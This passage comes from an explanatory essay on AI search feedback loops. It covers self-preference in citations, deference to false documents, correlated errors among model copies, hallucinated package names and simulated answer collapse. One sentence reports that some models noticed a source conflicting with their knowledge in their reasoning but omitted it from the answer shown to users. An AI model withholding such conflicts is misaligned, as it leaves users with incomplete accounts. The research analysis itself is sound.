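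In the first test, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA each scored single passages from 1 to 5. When told to rate how good a passage was, both scored the reworded versions above the human originals, much as Panickssery and colleagues would predict. When told to rate how well the passage answered a question, GPT-3.5 no longer had a significant preference, but LLaMA still favoured its own passages. On the Natural Questions collection, LLaMA gave its own false passages an average score of 3.31 and correct human-written ones 2.90.

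The second test is closer to how AI search works. The model received a question and two passages and had to answer from one of them. When both passages were correct, neither model consistently chose its own. When a correct human passage competed with the model's own false one, the model used the correct passage 67 to 81% of the time. LLaMA reached 81% on Natural Questions, where it had overrated its own false passages, so the bias in its scores didn't carry over to its answers.

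Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that correctness matters more than authorship. Their figures support this, but models that picked the correct passage 67 to 81% of the time still failed to do so in roughly a fifth to a third of cases. On questions that a model got wrong in all five attempts without a passage, it chose a true passage over a false one 57 to 60% of the time in three of the four combinations of model and collection, where chance would give 50%. In the fourth, LLaMA on Natural Questions, it did so 75% of the time. A loop matters most on questions like these, because the model can't check the page against what it knows.

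The models also sometimes preferred their own passage when both passages were false. On Natural Questions, they chose it 63 to 68% of the time, compared with 48 to 57% across a mix of both-true and both-false pairs. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe a rise for both models, but on the other collection, MS MARCO, only LLaMA showed one. In a data void, this small effect could determine which false claim persists.

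Druck and Smith reached the opposite conclusion about authorship with a newer model. In the simulation they analysed, GPT-5.2 Chat first answered a question from pages that ChatGPT had cited. A model expanded one of those answers into an online article, which replaced one of the original pages. GPT-5.2 Chat then answered again, with instructions to cite every page that informed its answer. It saw the pages in random order, without their web addresses.

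Across 101 questions comparing products, businesses or places, GPT-5.2 Chat cited the article it had written itself 38.9% of the time. It cited original pages that a detector had classed as AI-generated 9.4% of the time and human-written originals 7.4% of the time. In this test, AI authorship therefore made little difference unless the model had written the page itself. (The 38.9% is unrelated to the identical figure for the model-written share of ChatGPT's sources in January.)

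GPT-5.2 also scored the self-authored articles higher on quality, so Druck and Smith tried to control for quality in two ways. They first kept only the 193 pages that had scored 5 out of 5 for directness, organisation and relevance. Self-authored pages were still cited more often, at 38.2% compared with 13.3%. They then used a regression to estimate each factor's effect with the others, including all eight quality scores, held fixed. Self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to a page's chance of being cited, while being an AI-generated original added nothing.

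### Why both may be right

The two experiments use the word "own" for different things.

| | Chen, Jin and colleagues | Druck and Smith |
|---|---|---|
| The model's "own" page | A human passage that the model reworded | The model's own answer, expanded into an article |
| Type of question | One correct answer | Open lists, such as the best products of a kind |
| Pages on offer | Two | Five to ten |
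| Reading model | GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-5.2 Chat |
| What the researchers counted | Which passage the answer came from | Which pages the answer cited |

The most important difference is probably what the page says. Rewording a human passage gives it the model's style but keeps the human's information, so Chen, Jin and colleagues mostly tested style. When a model writes its own article, it also chooses what to say. In a side experiment, Chen, Jin and colleagues had models write passages directly from a question and its correct answer. GPT-3.5, which had been fairly neutral about reworded passages, chose the passages written this way 86% of the time on one collection and 75% on the other. LLaMA chose them 38% and 57% of the time. The sample was only 100 passages, but it shows that even an old model can strongly favour text written to fit the question.

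The type of question also matters. If two passages give different release years for an album, at least one is wrong, and a model has a reason to look for the better one. A list of the best restaurants isn't wrong in the same way, so a model can repeat the list it would have written anyway. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no self-preference in four families of models on a task where a program could check the result, but according to Żatuchin, the test couldn't rule out effects smaller than 13 points.

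The results may also disagree because newer models behave differently. Druck and Smith found that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also cited their own articles disproportionately, so the behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Running both experiments on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the experimental design, but nobody has done this.

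### What the citation gap could mean

Druck and Smith say they can't tell whether GPT-5.2 Chat favours its own articles for their style or because their content matches how it would answer. They also concede that the articles may have some other important quality they didn't measure.

One such quality is that each article is a digest of the other pages. It is based on an answer that drew on all the original pages, and all but one of those were still available when the model answered again. An article that combines the main points of ten pages is convenient to cite, and the model might have cited a careful person's digest just as often. The thoroughness score captures some of this, but two pages that both score 5 on a 1-to-5 scale can still differ a lot.

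In the digest example, the model also may not be agreeing with itself. The same question and nearly the same pages tend to produce nearly the same answer, so the article would match the new answer even if the model's weights favored no particular restaurant. The worry in the Tabulon example is different, because the model is inclined to answer "yes" before it reads anything and then finds a page with the same answer.

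*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that situation, though it tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. Each model wrote a background passage from the question alone, then read it alongside a Wikipedia passage retrieved by a search system. The researchers kept only questions for which exactly one of the two passages led to the right answer. GPT-4 answered correctly more than 90% of the time when that was its own passage, but only 18 to 19% of the time when it was the Wikipedia passage. No model did better than about 22% in the second case, even though each had answered those questions correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone.

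Tan and colleagues then tested whether the models were just agreeing with their own beliefs. They selected questions on which a model's answer from memory differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still followed its own passage on 68% of the Natural Questions cases and the Wikipedia passage on 13%. This shows that the preference doesn't depend on the passage repeating the model's answer from memory. It doesn't fully rule out belief, because a model that gives one answer when asked directly and another when it writes a passage has no settled belief, and both answers came from the same weights.

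Tan and colleagues found better evidence for two other causes. The models' passages used wording closer to the question than the Wikipedia passages did, and the preference for them was stronger where this difference was larger. The Wikipedia passages were also fragments, because the search system cut articles into blocks of about 100 words. When Tan and colleagues cut off the models' passages in the same way, the preference on Natural Questions shrank by about a third for GPT-3.5 and by almost two-thirds for the larger Llama 2 model. Both causes would favour the Tabulon upgrade guide over the changelog, whichever model wrote the guide.

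The models also favoured passages by other models, though usually less than their own. Żatuchin's reanalysis found a clear advantage for a model's own passages, but on average models from the same family (the two GPT models, or the two Llama models) favoured each other's almost as much, and with only four models the statistical test is weak. Żatuchin also argues that a model's own passage restates its prior beliefs, so this design cannot separate a preference for its own text from a preference for text it agrees with. This is a fair objection to treating the result as self-recognition, but it does less to ease concern about feedback loops, since a web page the model wrote will usually also match its beliefs.

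### Memory against the page

A model that accepts any page it reads can repeat a false claim without preferring its own writing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) traces how findings on this question have changed. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models mostly ignored the change and answered from memory. Xie and colleagues later showed that this happened because the swaps were crude, and that models readily deferred to false text when it was coherent and convincing.

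In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news. They changed the answer in a relevant document, by a little or a lot, and gave the document to the models. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus followed the document least often, 31% of the time, and GPT-3.5 most often, 63% of the time. GPT-4o followed it 61% of the time.

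Models were more likely to accept small errors than large ones. The correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. Models were also more likely to accept a document's answer when they had been less confident in their own. Unfortunately, a model's own mistakes will tend to seem plausible to it and to occur on questions where it is unsure.

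In a same-model loop, though, the false page usually agrees with what the model is inclined to believe, and the correct page conflicts with it. Encouragingly, Wu and colleagues found that when the model's own answer was wrong and the document was right, models used the document 79 to 90% of the time and kept their wrong answer only 4 to 7% of the time. An agent that finds only the Tabulon changelog will therefore probably believe it. But an agent that also finds a blog post agreeing with its own guess may favour the post. Tan and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues found this preference in models shown both supporting and opposing passages, which favoured the ones that matched their memory.

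More recent models still have the problem. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on professional-level questions in health, psychology and economics that all five could reliably answer. Each question came with a realistic document arguing for a wrong answer. In these multiple-choice tests, the models chose the document's answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others. On FaithEval, an older test whose false claims are more obvious, the models mostly rejected the false claims. Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. The Gemini model and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to the user.

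A single false document with no rival is an unusually hard test, but a second source doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues gave agents two passages that contradicted each other. An agent built on GPT-5 got 58.4% right when both passages were correct and 3.2% when they conflicted. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the low figure is probably due in part to strict scoring, which can mark a reply wrong for reporting both claims. Even so, every configuration with results on this test lost more than 30 points, although the agents could have used web search or other tools to settle the matter. Sun and colleagues also found that agents often noticed conflicts early in a long task but didn't resolve them or mention them at the end. Telling agents to report uncertainty often made them do so, but also made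 them somewhat less accurate.

### A test with false claims and new models

None of these experiments tested which page a current model relies on when it sees a false page it wrote alongside a correct page by someone else. Such a test would start with questions that have checkable answers and that the model often gets wrong without the web. Questions about small software libraries would work if the researchers could run the software to check the answers.

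For each question, the researchers would need three pages making the same false claim, one written by the model from its own wrong answer, one by a different company's model and one by a person. The model would also write a page giving the correct answer, which would have its style but contradict its belief. If the model followed its own false page but not its own correct one, the cause would be agreement with its belief. If it followed both more often than the equivalent pages by other writers, the cause would be style. All the pages should be about equally long, complete and direct, since Tan and colleagues showed how much those features matter.

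The researchers would then shuffle each false page into a set of perhaps ten search results that includes the real source. They should count wrong answers as well as citations, because a model can cite a page to disagree with it. Also asking the same questions without the false page would give an estimate of s, the effect of reading wrong pages in the worked model. Removing the real source from the results would show how much more often the model answers wrongly in a data void. Agents should be free to search again or run the software, as they would be in practice.

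The number of models matters more than the number of trials for detecting whether a model prefers its own text. By Żatuchin's calculation, a design with five models and 200 trials for each pairing of writer and reader would detect a five-point preference only about two times in three. With eight models, the chance rises to 86%, about the same as with five models and 3,000 trials per pairing. The models should include several from each company, so that the test can distinguish a preference for a model's own text from a preference for text by other models from the same company. The test should cost little because it needs only one round, whereas Druck and Smith often spent $5 or more per question because their simulations ran for many rounds.

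## Whether copies of one model make the same mistakes

A model can rely on a false page that it wrote only if at least one copy made the mistake first, and the more copies make the same mistake, the more such pages it can find. Researchers can test whether copies make the same mistakes or different ones by asking a model the same question many times and comparing its wrong answers.

### Two groups with the same error rate

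Suppose 100 copies of a model answer the same 50 questions, and each copy gets 2% of them wrong. If the errors are random, about two copies will be wrong on a typical question, probably with different claims. The chance that ten or more are wrong on any given question is about 1 in 29,000. If all 100 copies instead share one false belief, they all get the same question wrong and the other 49 right.

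The group with random errors and the group with a shared false belief both score 98%, so average accuracy doesn't distinguish them. A majority vote corrects every error in the random group and none in the other. If every copy publishes its answers, the random group produces two wrong pages in 100 on every question, while the group with the false belief produces 100 identical wrong pages on one question.

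In the worked model's terms, the random group has a starting error rate, b, of 2% on every question. The other group has a b of zero on 49 questions and 100% on the last, where a loop would add no errors because every copy is already wrong. A loop adds most to errors that some copies make and others don't.

### How steadily one model errs

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for random error. The study usually sampled each model at least 30 times per question and split the model's error into bias and variance. Bias, the repeated part, is how far the model's average answer lies from the truth, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, variance accounted for a growing share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Failures often disappeared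 when the model was run again.

The evidence is less reassuring for short factual questions. As models in the Qwen3 family got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent only on the hardest ones. Answering whether Tabulon 5 opens old files takes little reasoning, so errors on that question would probably be consistent.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, dispute the main finding, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same raw data. In their own experiment, 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered 175 questions 20 times each, and each model held a single position on 71 to 94% of the questions. But the researchers chose questions that a sensible respondent would answer the same way every time, such as whether it is fine to drive after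 four beers. They also didn't measure whether the answers were true, so the result doesn't show how consistent the models are when they are wrong.

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran each model three times on a visual puzzle whose answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence 42% of the time for Kimi K3, 46.5% for GPT-5.4, 59.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 74% for GLM-4.6V, with Kimi K3 the lowest and GLM-4.6V the highest of the models tested. There are so many possible sequences that random errors would rarely match this often, although some wrong sequences are more likely than others. The puzzle tests vision, so the percentages may not apply to factual errors.

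Some errors repeat because of what the model learned. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that change with the wording of the prompt, which suggest guessing, from errors that persist whatever the wording, which suggest a misconception from the training data. In its example, two versions of Llama 3 made the same mistake on a medical question, but only one kept choosing the same wrong answer when the researchers shuffled the answer options.

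Ignorance can also lead copies of a model to make the same error. If the model knows nothing about Tabulon 5, nearly all of its copies may still say "yes," because new versions of software usually open old files.

### What ten agents are worth

If agents share their errors, ten of them carry less information than ten independent ones. The correlation ρ measures how much they share. It is 0 if one agent's error on a question says nothing about whether another erred, and 1 if they always err on the same questions. When N agents each have errors of variance σ², the variance of their average is

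σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Independent agents would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measures the correlation ρ for four families of small open models. Separate runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Ten such agents are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68)). The correlation between models from different families was 0.40.

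| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.40 (different families) | 2.2 | 2.5 | At most 2.5 |
| 0.68 (same model) | 1.4 | 1.5 | At most 1.5 |

Adding copies soon stops helping because copies whose errors have correlation ρ are worth at most 1/ρ independent agents. Begin and colleagues checked this in simulated prediction markets, where copies of Llama 3.1 bet on the answers to questions. Accuracy stayed between 66 and 70% with 5 to 40 agents, while a single agent scored 70.2%.

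Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, spreads the errors out, at a price. Going from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely affected accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell from 69% to 62%. With older models, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, also found that changing the temperature or asking for a persona didn't restore the variety of human-written book reviews and code. (The narrowing had a good side, since the models' code was more often correct and efficient.)

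Training seems to cause part of the correlation. Developers often finish a model by training it to favour answers that people, or a system imitating them, prefer. Begin and colleagues compared one series of models before and after this step. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version with 70 billion parameters. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so this step can make errors both rarer and more alike.

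The figure of 1.4 is based on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, which may inflate the correlation. Each question offered only two answers, so any two agents that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and they answered without searching the web. An agent that can find a good page should make fewer errors, which lowers b even if the remaining errors are just as correlated.

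### Hard questions or shared beliefs

Other companies' models can dilute an error only if they don't make it themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one set and 42% on the other. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

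Models' errors can line up just because some questions are harder than others, without any common cause in the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same kind of data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it turned slightly negative. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers, so this is partly a criticism of his own earlier baseline.

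But the correction can also hide real similarity between models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors looked uncorrelated, because the questions those models got wrong were counted as difficult. Adding models from other companies brought the correlation back. On one of the two question sets, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were really similar. On the other, where many open models were tested, they concluded that some similarity remained, and it seemed to depend on who had built the models.

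Two separate runs of one model on the same prompt make their random choices independently, so their errors can correlate only because some questions are harder for that model than others. Difficulty in this sense accounts for the entire 0.68 correlation between copies. The 0.40 correlation between families suggests that other models share more than half of that difficulty, though differences in accuracy make the comparison rough.

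The baseline matters for the remedy because replacing some copies with another company's model won't help much if a question defeats every model. It matters less to someone who searches for the answer and finds forty pages repeating one false claim. For her, it matters more whether the wrong answers coincide or scatter, and a hard question can lead to either. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes questions on which most attempts converge on the same wrong answer, and cites evidence that a majority vote on hard questions can do worse than a single attempt.

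Models can easily give the same wrong answer by chance on a multiple-choice test, because the test supplies the wrong answers. But they also err in the same direction on forecasts, where no wrong answers are supplied. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models when scientific results would become public. All of them tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of four months for Llama 3.3 and more than two years for GPT-4o.

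### Packages that don't exist

Software gives a better test because a wrong answer can be almost any string of letters. Programmers install ready-made packages by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), and language models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models from four companies and checked every package name against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions used invented names.

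All five models invented the same 104 package names, out of 2,282 invented names in total. On average, two models shared about 22% of the names that either of them invented. If each model made up names at random, there would be hardly any overlap. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that models from several companies learn the informal names that tutorials often use for packages, or that models apply a naming convention too broadly.

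However, Churilov cites a 2024 study in which 81% of the invented names came from only one model. For these names, a loop of agents running the same model would differ from a loop of mixed models, because other companies' models wouldn't repeat the error. A single model does reuse invented names across different prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented names 1,098 times but used only 605 different ones, so each appeared almost twice on average. Churilov took only one answer per prompt, though, so these figures don't show how often a model repeats a name when asked the same thing again.

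In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a system around small coding models. When it detects an invented or suspicious package, it retries at rising temperatures and then hands the prompt to a stronger model. When the stronger model belonged to the same family, about 84% of the first model's failures recurred. Raj and Sahu recommend falling back to a model from a different family.

An agent can check a package name much more easily than most claims on the web, because trying to install a missing package produces an error. That protection fails if an attacker has registered the invented name. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the names within six months, at least one of them with malware.

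### Whether agents search for the same things

Copies that share an error may reach the same pages even when their users ask different questions, because the agents write the searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that chat agents turn each prompt into several queries, with a median of two for Claude and four for Grok, and that these queries contain far fewer words than the prompts. Two users may describe their upgrade problems in long and quite different messages, and their agents may still both search for "Tabulon 5 compatibility".

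In *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) ran four copies of an agent on the same question and scored the difference between their first queries from 0 (the same words) to 1 (no words in common). With Qwen3-8B, scores clustered around 0.2. The questions that all four copies failed tended to be those where their first queries were most alike and they fetched mostly the same documents. In one case, the copies had to find the NASA award number for a researcher's work. All four put every name in the question into nearly the same query, found the same wrong number in a different paper, and ran out of attempts.

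Hard questions could explain part of that pattern, so an intervention is more informative. Murali and colleagues had the model write 16 candidate queries at once, picked the four that differed most, and started one copy from each. The average difference rose to about 0.85. On questions that combine several facts, the chance that at least one of the four copies found the right answer rose by an average of five to seven percentage points across five models. Raising the temperature also helped, but always by less. So the similarity of the queries lowers accuracy, and random variation alone doesn't remove it.

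Searching again may not turn up anything new either. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that agents that more often issued two nearly identical queries in a row were less accurate (rank correlation −0.83), though it's a small sample of six agents.

These studies gave every copy the same question. None measured how much an agent's queries converge when many people describe the same need in their own words. A researcher could test this by collecting 50 users' descriptions of one problem, having an agent search from each, and counting how many of the retrieved pages overlap. Query diversity is a plausible defence against shared errors, but its strength is unknown, and it is probably weaker for agents than for people who type their own searches.

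If the agents read the same pages, differences between them matter less. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), three models from different companies that read the same false context agreed almost perfectly and were wrong 99% of the time. Reading from the web also doesn't by itself restore variety in answers to open questions. *DIVERGE* (2026) found that answers based on retrieved pages formed their own tight cluster, about as uniform as the answers models gave without searching.

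### Why chance doesn't always dilute an error

Murali and colleagues found that the first query largely determined the rest of the search. Copies that started with different queries kept searching differently, and varying later queries as well brought little further gain. An urn of coloured balls illustrates how an early accident can have the same lasting effect on a whole topic.

Suppose an urn holds nine blue balls, which represent correct pages, and one red ball, which represents a false page. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. The drawn ball is the page an agent reads, and the added ball is the page its user then publishes. The process favours neither colour, so the average red share over many urns stays at 10%.

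In a single urn, however, the first draw moves the red share to either 18% or 9%, while a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls can move it by only a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles at a level that depends mostly on the first few draws. Starting from one red ball and nine blue, the chance that the final red share exceeds x is (1 − x)⁹, so about 37% of urns end with less than 5% red, 13% with more than 20%, and 4% with more than 30%.

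Starting with more balls makes the share of red less likely to drift far from its starting value. With 10 red and 90 blue, the share still starts at 10%, but it almost always ends between 4% and 17%. This is one reason to worry more about a data void than about a well-covered subject with the same proportion of errors.

In the worked model's terms, the urn is a loop in which every new page copies an old one, ranking is neutral, and the gain is exactly one. Fresh pages from people who know the answer bring the gain below one, so the red share shrinks towards zero. If half of the new pages are independent and correct, the expected red share halves each time the number of pages quadruples. If only a tenth are, the number of pages must grow about 1,000-fold to halve the share, and few topics will ever have that many.

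The urn also assumes that each agent follows a single page. If an agent instead reads three pages and goes with the majority, it ends up wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³, where x is the share of pages that are wrong. When 10% of the pages are wrong, the agent is wrong only 2.8% of the time, so comparing pages reduces the error. But if chance has left 60% of the pages wrong early on, the agent is wrong 65% of the time, and the topic drifts further from the truth. Chen and colleagues' stores of notes show a similar split, with most ending up either nearly clean or nearly all false. The uniform answers at the end of most of Druck and Smith's simulations are a looser parallel.

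## What happened when researchers ran the loop in simulation

Four studies have simulated the full loop, in which models write, researchers add the text to what models read next, and the cycle repeats for 5 to 60 rounds. Two checked whether the answers were true or false, and the other two measured only how similar the answers became.

### Factual questions over ten rounds

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, ran the earliest of the four simulations. (This group is separate from the one that studied stores of notes and the one that tested models as readers.) They drew 200 questions from each of four public collections of factual questions and started with a store of human-written documents. Five language models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 2, each wrote a 100-word background document for every question from memory, and the researchers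 added these 4,000 documents to the store. In every later round, a search method fetched the top five documents for each question, each model wrote a new document from those five and its own knowledge, and the researchers added the new documents to the store. They kept the human-written documents but added no new ones. They ran ten rounds with each of ten search methods, from BM25 alone to dense retrieval with a re-ranker.

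Human-written text quickly fell in the search rankings. When each question had five generated documents, these already took 20 to 58% of the top five places under BM25, depending on the question set, and 81 to 86% under BGE, a dense retriever. By the tenth round, each question had 50 generated documents, enough to fill the top 50 results, and human-written text made up less than 10% of those results on all four question sets.

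Retrieval found correct answers more often at first, then less often. The models could already answer many of the questions, so their first documents often helped. With BM25 on a set of trivia questions, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. But between the first round and the tenth, this retrieval accuracy fell by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA. The accuracy of the models' own answers stayed about the same.

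An invented example shows how retrieval accuracy can fall while answer accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the top five results for each of those 60 include a correct document. For 15 of the 40 it gets wrong, the top five also include a correct document, which the model read but didn't follow. Retrieval accuracy is then 75% and answer accuracy is 60%. With each round, the model adds more wrong documents on those 15 questions, until they push the correct ones out of the top five. Retrieval accuracy drops by a fifth, to 60%, but answer accuracy stays at 60% because the model was already getting those questions wrong.

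Chen, He and colleagues found that by the tenth round, the documents fetched for questions the models got right almost always contained the correct answer, while those fetched for questions they got wrong almost never did. Answers changed most between the first and second rounds, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. After that, the answers to fewer than 1% of questions changed in each round.

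The loop therefore pushed the documents that could have corrected the models down the search rankings, though it didn't make the models wrong more often. In the Tabulon case, the changelog would still be in the index, but below 50 upgrade guides with the answer "yes". A user doing her own search, or a more careful model, might have found it in the first round but would not have by the tenth.

Better models only partly make up for this. Another version of the experiment used better models to write the text over time, from one with half a billion parameters in the first round to GPT-3.5 and two others in the last three rounds. Answer accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, but the share of questions with a correct answer in BM25's top 20 results fell from 68.5% to 47.5%, and the human-written share of the top five fell from 77.7% to 5.8%. Since the search results were getting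 worse, the improvement probably came from knowledge already stored in the later models.

The results were less reassuring when the researchers planted errors. GPT-3.5 made up wrong answers to each question, the researchers picked one at random, and all five models were asked to write documents supporting it. Only about half of the documents stated and supported the false answer. These documents replaced the first batch. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the false answer then became more common in the models' output than the true one, and it was still there after ten rounds. Its share fell slightly over time, which Chen, He and colleagues attribute to the models' own knowledge or to human-written documents that they retrieved early on. BM25 ranked fewer of the false documents near the top than the three dense retrievers did, and the models repeated the false answer less often when they used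 BM25.

The researchers also tried two defences. One used a detector to fill the top five with documents it classed as human-written. This kept the human share of the top five above 30% on Natural Questions, but answer accuracy fell on all four question sets, by over 14% on the trivia questions, perhaps because the detector also threw out good human-written documents. The other defence replaced the most repetitive document whenever the top five were too alike. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but few human-written documents survived. Both defences slowed the loss of human text but did not stop it.

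This study is a fairly harsh test of search but a mild test of the models. Every round added five new documents written for the exact question to be searched next, far more than most questions on the web attract. But the models could often answer the questions from memory. They also read each other's documents, so only about a fifth of the generated text that a model could find was its own. Documents from the other models would therefore contradict errors specific to one model more than in a same-model loop.

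### Answers that converge on one list

Druck and Smith used questions with many reasonable answers and left out factual ones, so their simulations show how a loop affects the variety of answers. In each round, a model answered one question ten times from a set of web pages. The starting pages were ones that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. The model then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, as in the citation test described earlier, and these joined or replaced the pages for the next round. The three designs differ in how quickly the model's own articles come to dominate the set. The table gives the share of questions whose answers had collapsed, before any feedback and at the end.

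| Design | What happens each round | Rounds | Comparison questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | Articles made from all ten answers replace every page | 10 | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | One article replaces one original page | 20 | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | One article joins a pool, and a search tool picks the ten best passages | 30 | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
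| Search, larger test | The same | Up to 30 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

The first three rows come from GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 comparison and 57 general questions, and the last comes from GPT-5.2 on 742 and 102.

Response collapse on a comparison question means that all ten answers name exactly the same products, businesses or places. This is a strict test, since a restaurant missing from just one answer means the answers have not collapsed. On a general question, GPT-5.2 compares ten pairs of answers, and the answers have collapsed if it classes every pair as paraphrases.

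Of the 1,528 runs, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 88% of runs collapsed in Replace All and Replace One, where the model has to read its own articles, compared with about 75% in the Search design, where those articles compete with the original pages. The Search design is closer to how AI search works, so the best single number is probably the 73.9% from its test with 742 comparison questions. The starting figures also matter, because in one test the answers to nearly a third of the general questions were already uniform before any feedback.

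(In the larger test, the researchers stopped a run once every pair of answers had been paraphrases for four rounds in a row, so a run that might have drifted apart again still counted as collapsed. This probably made little difference, since the smaller Search test had no such rule and gave a similar result.)

One question asked for the best current streamers on Twitch, a live-video site. In the first round, Kai Cenat appeared in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. Kai Cenat and xQc were in all ten, and Ninja, who had been in many of the first answers, was in none.

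A single page written by the model can be enough to start the collapse, but usually isn't. After one round of Replace One, when one of the five to ten pages was the model's own, 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed, up from 3% at the start. Replacing every page raised the figure only to 28.7%, so about three-quarters of the questions needed more rounds in either design. The speed of the effect fits with the finding that GPT-5.2 Chat cites its own articles far more often than other pages.

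When Druck and Smith ran the simulation without adding any self-authored pages, the answers didn't collapse and varied only as much as expected from repeated sampling. This control rules out the questions and the repeated sampling as causes of the convergence. It doesn't show that the pages had to come from the same model. Druck and Smith leave testing a model that retrieves another model's articles to future work.

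The collapse happened with more than one company's model. In Replace One, the answers to comparison questions collapsed in 80% of runs with Gemini 3 Pro and 92% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On general questions, the figures were 69% and 98%. Questions whose first answers were long and named many different things were a little more resistant to collapse, but the strongest of these correlations was only −0.34.

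Druck and Smith ran 68 preliminary experiments and rejected several settings that made answers collapse faster, such as short articles, unedited answers in place of articles, and longer passages in the search index. The result therefore doesn't seem to come from choosing the most dramatic set-up, but they didn't look for settings that would prevent collapse.

### Why different answers survive each time

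When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, each run kept a different set of streamers. This happened because of the same kind of sampling that removed the 2 from the reweighted die. In Search and Replace One, each new article contains only the names in one randomly chosen answer, so a streamer who appears in a fifth of the answers is missing from four in five of those articles.

Riis gives the general formula for text generators that learn from their own output. If a word has frequency p and the next batch of text contains M words, the chance that the word is missing from the batch is

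(1 − p)^M

Replace All is roughly equivalent, with ten answers in place of M words. A streamer named in a fifth of the answers would be missing from all ten new articles about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), compared with about 0.1% for a streamer named in half of them. Rare names therefore disappear first, but common ones can disappear too. Of the names that appeared in all ten of the first answers, 7 to 10% had dropped out by the end, including *Half-Life* in a run about the best video games ever made.

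The models also exaggerated whatever was already common, so chance isn't the whole explanation. When about five of the ten pages mentioned a name, nearly all the answers did. This pushes popular names towards appearing in every answer, and it could do the same for a popular mistake. But nothing in the process favours a better answer over a worse one. A false claim that appears in a few early answers might spread to every answer in one run and vanish in the next, and these simulations give no reason to expect one outcome more than the other.

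In the simulation, every chosen answer becomes an article, whereas on the web people and search engines filter out some of them. Riis proves that such filters can change the long-run result. When simple text generators publish everything they produce, the public text ends up with no more structure than a short-memory generator can reproduce. When they choose what to publish by a standard such as correctness or novelty, the text keeps some of its deeper structure however many rounds follow. These results are about models that learn from text, not about search, so they suggest only that a simulation without a filter may overstate how far answers narrow.

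### Different models converging

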